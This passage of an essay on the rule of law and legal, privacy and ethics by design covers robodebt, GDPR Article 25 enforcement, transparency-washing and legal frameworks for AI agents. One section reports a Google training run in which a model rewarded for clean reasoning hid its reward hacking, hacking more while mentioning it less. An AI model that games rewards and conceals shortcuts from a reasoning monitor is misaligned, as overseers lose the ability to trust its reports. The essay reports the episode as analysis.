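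The consequences have continued into 2026. In March, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) announced that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In June, the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (2026) reported in September that the payments were due before the end of the year. The government planned a law to stop them from counting as income and reducing people's benefits.

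The Royal Commission proposed that automated systems have a clear route to review and a plain explanation of how they work, and that independent experts have access to their rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions, but it did not recommend abandoning automation. An agency could build some of these safeguards into its software, but it would still need reviewers with the authority to overrule the software.

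### Designing for protection

Hildebrandt's alternative is legal protection by design: designing systems so that people can still contest decisions and exercise their rights in practice. She distinguishes it from "legal by design", which translates legal norms into software to make compliance automatic. In her lecture slides *Legal by Design?* (2021), Hildebrandt asks why nobody should create an algorithm for the rule of law and suggests that the idea is a contradiction in terms. For her, the rule of law depends on institutions that can check one another, and a program that settled every dispute would leave them no role.

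In robodebt, legal protection by design might have required the agency to show Priya the calculation, suspend the debt while she replied, and give her access to an official who could cancel it. A programmer can build a suspension without defining fairness, so this approach avoids much of the translation problem. It also differs from ethics by design because its requirements come from legislation and democratic participation rather than a designer's own moral preferences.

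An agency determined to collect money could still leave these features out, or include them and ignore the replies. Hildebrandt's approach therefore needs legislation to require the features and courts to enforce it. Zalnieriute and colleagues ask whether technology can guarantee the rule of law. Hildebrandt in effect answers no, and asks instead how technology can support existing institutions.

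Bisoyi holds blockchain systems themselves to the standard of the rule of law, but she offers no guarantee either. She warns of "crypto-legalism", an unthinking obedience to coded rules, and matches its characteristics with design features that could reduce them. Where code acts instantly, designers should make it possible to defer the action. Where it is obscure, they should make it transparent, and where it is rigid or hard to alter, they should give users some way to reconfigure it. She places all of these under the "umbrella" of due process.

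A blockchain loan might seize the borrower's collateral as soon as a payment is late. A designer following Bisoyi could add a week in which the borrower may object that the payment arrived on time. Someone would then have to judge the objection and have the power to stop the seizure, so the system would depend on a trusted person, as a land registry that allows corrections does. Accepting that dependence is reasonable because it allows due process.

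In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose applying coded rules to AI agents, programs that choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. They argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for what it did, a problem they call the "legal attribution gap". Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), each agent would appear in a register as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. A "smart legal instrument" attached to the agent would set the terms on which it may act, and software would evaluate those terms as the agent operates. A clause in the instrument could bring in the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment.

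Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent may spend up to A$10,000 on an order. Software can check that limit before the order goes out. If the instrument also requires the agent to accept only "reasonable" delivery terms, the problem of translating law into code returns. Blycha and colleagues provide for "semantic evaluation" as well as deterministic clauses, but the person or system interpreting "reasonable" could still get it wrong, and a court might not hear about the mistake until much later.

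The contestability argument is weaker here than it was against robodebt. If AULA blocks the hospital's order, the agent has no right to a hearing, and an employee can place the order by hand. People on the other side of a transaction still need protection, and the proposal is strongest here because a supplier harmed by an agent would know whom to sue.

Blycha and colleagues claim that infrastructure like AULA is a precondition for legal and economic systems to keep working once machines act alongside people. Even if they are right, such infrastructure would not be enough on its own. AULA would help courts hold someone responsible for an agent, but it could not make the courts independent or the laws fair. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation and governance of the register among their open questions. Governance matters because whoever controls the register could decide which agents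 may operate.

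## What does the record of privacy by design and ethics by design add?

Privacy specialists have tried since the 1990s to build legal protection into technology, and a similar effort for ethics followed. Zalnieriute and colleagues mention neither effort in their abstract. The comparison with privacy and ethics comes from other scholars, most of whom wrote about data protection or software design in general.

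### Privacy by design

Ann Cavoukian, who became Ontario's information and privacy commissioner in 1997, developed privacy by design in the 1990s and later condensed it into seven principles. Under these principles, designers should prevent privacy problems instead of fixing them afterwards, and should protect the privacy even of people who never change their settings. Cavoukian also held that protecting privacy need not make a product less useful.

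These principles had no legal force. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has applied since May 2018, turned the idea into a duty for the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put data protection principles into effect, both when planning how to use the data and when using them. What is appropriate depends on the available technology, the cost and the risk to people. Under a separate paragraph of the article, the controller may by default use only the data it needs for each purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them.

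Suppose a city library commissions an app for borrowing books. An engineer can encrypt the loan records and make the software delete each one 30 days after the book is returned, and a tester can check that both features work. It is harder to say whether the library needs borrowers' dates of birth. If it only has to keep children from borrowing adult films, it could just record whether each borrower is an adult. No test can settle whether it is fair to recommend books to a teenager based on loans that her parents can also see. Even the deletion date depends on a legal judgment, because someone had to decide that 30 days was long enough to keep the records.

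In *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded* (2014), the Dutch legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes examined the most literal reading of the draft Article 25, under which designers would embed data protection law in software so that the system complied automatically. They identified five complications and concluded that nobody should read the provision this way. Their argument applies the translation problem to privacy. As an alternative, they proposed encouraging the right mindset among the people who build and run these systems.

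Irit Hadar and colleagues studied that mindset in *Privacy by designers* (2018), using in-depth interviews with 27 software developers from different fields. The developers tended to discuss privacy in terms of data security, so they thought mainly about outsiders who might steal data and much less about what their own organisation might do with it. The organisation's attitude to privacy also strongly influenced their practice. The interviews predate the GDPR's application, and the sample is too small to show how common this outlook is. But a developer who shared it would encrypt the library's loan records without asking why the library kept them. In a land registry, the same developer might guard against hackers but overlook what the minister could do with the records.

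The Norwegian legal scholar Dag Wiese Schartum faults both the concept of privacy by design and the people applying it. In *Crafting Digital Transparency*, Koulu reports his objection that the concept is too broad to give engineers a common method. Schartum proposes dividing the work into the design of a system's architecture, data, processes and interface. This would help the library's engineers find the decisions they have to make, though they would still need a lawyer's help with some of them.

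### Enforcing Article 25

Regulators have found default settings relatively easy to judge. In September 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million over its treatment of children's data in the second half of 2020. TikTok had made the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 public by default, so anyone could see what they posted. The commission held that this breached Article 25.

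Fairness was harder to judge. TikTok had shown children pop-ups that nudged them towards public settings, and the commission's draft decision did not treat this as unfair. After a German regulator objected, the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national regulators, told the commission to add a finding of unfairness. The board also had serious doubts about TikTok's age checks, but it did not have enough information about the technology available in 2020 to find a breach.

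In December 2024, the Irish commission fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach that affected about 29 million Facebook accounts. Of that, €240 million was for failures under Article 25. This fine and the earlier one are large enough to give the duty force, but officials imposed them three and six years after the events, once they had examined the design and found it inadequate. Article 25 therefore still depends on outside enforcement, which design was supposed to make less necessary.

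A feature that serves one legal value can obstruct another. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but the Oxford Internet Institute points out that it is unclear how anyone will enforce this right on a blockchain, which is designed to be hard to alter. Georgia publishes only hashes of its land records, which eases the conflict but does not necessarily remove it, because a hash can still relate to an identifiable person.

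Baquero's *Layers of privacy in the blockchain* criticises the usual practice of responding to such conflicts with more privacy technology. How much privacy a blockchain should provide is partly a legal and policy choice, and a purely technical solution can hide that choice from the people it affects. Baquero wants people to be able to take part in these systems and contest what they do.

### Old rules in running software

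A design that reflects the law correctly today may not do so later. Almada's "Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures" (*European Journal of Risk Regulation*, 2023) describes regulation by design as a two-stage process. First, the law requires designers to build a requirement into a system. The finished system then applies the designers' interpretation of that requirement to everyone who uses it.

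Almada gives the example of a rule in the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, that high-risk AI systems must be accurate enough for their purpose. One designer might choose the most accurate model available, while another might accept slightly lower accuracy for a model that its users can understand. Both could comply, but the public would get a different system depending on which choice an unelected designer made. Defenders of automation say that it removes arbitrary decisions by officials, but Almada replies that it can replace them with arbitrary decisions by designers.

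This gets worse over time through what Almada calls entrenchment, which is much the same problem as Kennedy's ossification. Judges can reinterpret an old statute without changing its wording, but outdated code can keep running for decades. Businesses and government offices still rely on mainframe programs from the 1970s or earlier, and many of the people who understood them have retired or died. Replacing these programs may not help much, because designers often have to make the new system behave like the old one.

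Almada suggests several ways to keep software open to change:

- Regulators could require designers to keep checking and updating a system, and could recall software that poses unacceptable risks.
- Pools of shared knowledge could preserve an understanding of old technology after its creators leave.
- Designers could build software in modules, so that a programmer can replace one rule without rebuilding everything, and keep logs that help trace a bad outcome to its source.
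- People affected by a system could take part in designing it, although Almada doubts that this can fully represent people who are not yet born.

These measures are practical, and engineers are already familiar with modules and logs. They make updates possible, but someone still has to choose to make them, and a government that benefits from an outdated interpretation has little reason to pay for an update.

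Entrenchment can also protect people. Almada compares it with a constitution, which is deliberately hard to amend. If the library's app never stores borrowing histories, a later government can't seize past records to find out who read what. The danger of entrenchment depends on what the designers fix in place, and Almada considers it more severe when the requirements concern fundamental rights or the rule of law.

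### From ethical principles to requirements

Ethics by design starts from broader principles than data protection law does. In 2021 the European Commission published *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, which guides AI researchers seeking EU funding. Researchers who follow it begin with six principles, including fairness and respect for human agency. From these they derive requirements for the system, then assign tasks to each phase of development, from setting objectives to testing the result.

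A team building software to rank job applicants might turn fairness into a requirement that the ranking not disadvantage women. The engineers would check how many women appear in the training data and later compare the software's error rates for women and men. The software could meet this requirement and still disadvantage disabled applicants, because nobody had thought to test for that. The team also couldn't learn from the error rates whether an employer should rank people this way at all. Each step makes fairness easier to measure but leaves out part of what it means.

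Koulu draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum to explain why building values into technology is difficult. Designers have to discover which values matter, translate them between disciplines, resolve conflicts among them, and then check whether the finished product promotes them. Koulu adds that people do this work in ordinary workplaces, under tight budgets, and settle many disagreements by compromise, and that choices that look trivial can have serious legal effects.

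One such case reached Finland's Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of official action. An employment authority had built a web service for unemployed people claiming benefits, but had optimised and tested it only for laptops. Most jobseekers used phones, on which they could not reach some important content. Some failed to fill in required information, and the authority demanded money back from them. The design had much the same effect as a rule against people without laptops. The Chancellor criticised the authority under the constitutional principle of good administration for not considering how its users would reach the service.

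### Koulu's critique of transparency by design

Transparency is both an ethical principle and a legal one, and the GDPR requires controllers to build it into their use of data. Koulu argues that in practice this becomes a question of how to present information. The controller tells people in clear language what happens to their data, and may use performance indicators to show that it has. Koulu considers this circular because it tries to achieve transparency by providing transparent information.

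Users still cannot see who designed the system. A Finnish jobseeker could have received a clear notice about her data without learning that nobody had tested the form on a phone. Koulu therefore wants transparency about the design process, including who took part and whose needs came first. She also proposes borrowing the idea of access to justice, so that designers would treat a person's ability to get through the system as a legal value. Before launching the service, the employment authority could have measured how many jobseekers were able to complete the form on a phone.

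Koulu acknowledges that her proposal has weaknesses, since indicators may be meant to measure things that cannot be measured, and a consultation can make a decision look legitimate without influencing it. She answers that an imperfect indicator can at least start an argument about whom the designers had in mind. Her essay is a theoretical critique, so it does not establish that open design processes produce fairer systems. The Finnish case does support her narrower point, though, that people can understand what happens to their data and still be unable to use the service.

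### Transparency-washing

Zalnieriute takes the criticism of transparency further in *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* (2021). She discusses initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook and argues that such companies promote transparency partly because it draws attention away from their concentrated power and how they use it. She calls this "a corporate agenda of procedural fetishism" in her subtitle.

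A social network might publish a detailed report every six months on how many posts it removed and why. Journalists would compare the figures, academics would ask for better categories, and the company would promise improvements, but few people would ask why one company should decide what a billion people can read. The report may distract people from that question even if it is entirely accurate.

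The argument about transparency-washing creates some difficulty for the rule-of-law standard that Zalnieriute shares with Bennett Moses and Williams, because that standard is formal and procedural and includes transparency. A powerful institution could largely meet it without becoming any less powerful. The argument and the standard are compatible if good procedure is necessary for the rule of law but insufficient to limit power. Still, a reader who takes transparency-washing seriously has a reason to prefer a more demanding standard.

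The best reply is that people cannot challenge what they do not know about. According to Koulu, guidelines from European data protection authorities also treat understanding how an organisation uses data as a precondition for contesting that use. The disabled people in Idaho learned how the state's formula had cut their care budgets only after they sued. If the state had published the formula, they could have found the errors sooner.

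Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of disclosure. A company that chooses what to publish can pick the figures that flatter it, while a court order or an independent audit gives that choice to someone else. Diver (2022), in *Digisprudence*, likewise doubts that a culture of openness is enough. He notes that Lessig's main remedy for the power of programmers was transparency, including open source code. Diver would instead hold software to standards of legitimacy during design and block the release of any code that fails them.

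### Google's accidental experiment

A recent episode in AI training shows what can happen when a visible sign of good conduct becomes a target. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it partly to detect "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per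 cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

Someone monitoring only the wording would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any product, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

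The Google episode shows the risk of treating a proxy as the value itself, although Google was not trying to instil a legal value and the episode is not direct evidence of whether a model could learn one. If a ministry cut an agency's budget for every error the agency recorded, officials might record fewer errors without making fewer. Koulu's usability indicators could fail in the same way if an authority's funding depended on them. Google now cites the run as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A government that relies on officials to report mistakes has a similar reason not to punish them for doing so.

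### Why the rule of law may be harder

Privacy by design has worked best where an engineer could build a specific protection and someone outside the organisation could enforce it. TikTok, for example, did not write the GDPR and could not dismiss the Irish Data Protection Commission, which enforced it. But a government that commissions software may also write the law that the software applies, appoint the people who inspect it and set their budget.

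The difference is one of degree, because privacy law also binds governments and the GDPR requires its regulators to be independent. But the GDPR lets each member state decide whether and to what extent regulators can fine its public authorities, so a state can exempt its own agencies from a fine that a private company would have to pay for the same design.

Designers can also often protect privacy simply by making a system collect less data, since even the system's owner can't access data that nobody collected. The rule of law has no such simple protection, because a government has to decide who owns a house, who has won an election and who qualifies for a benefit. The designer has to let the government make these decisions while leaving someone else able to overrule them, and that person's authority may have to come from the same government that commissioned the system.
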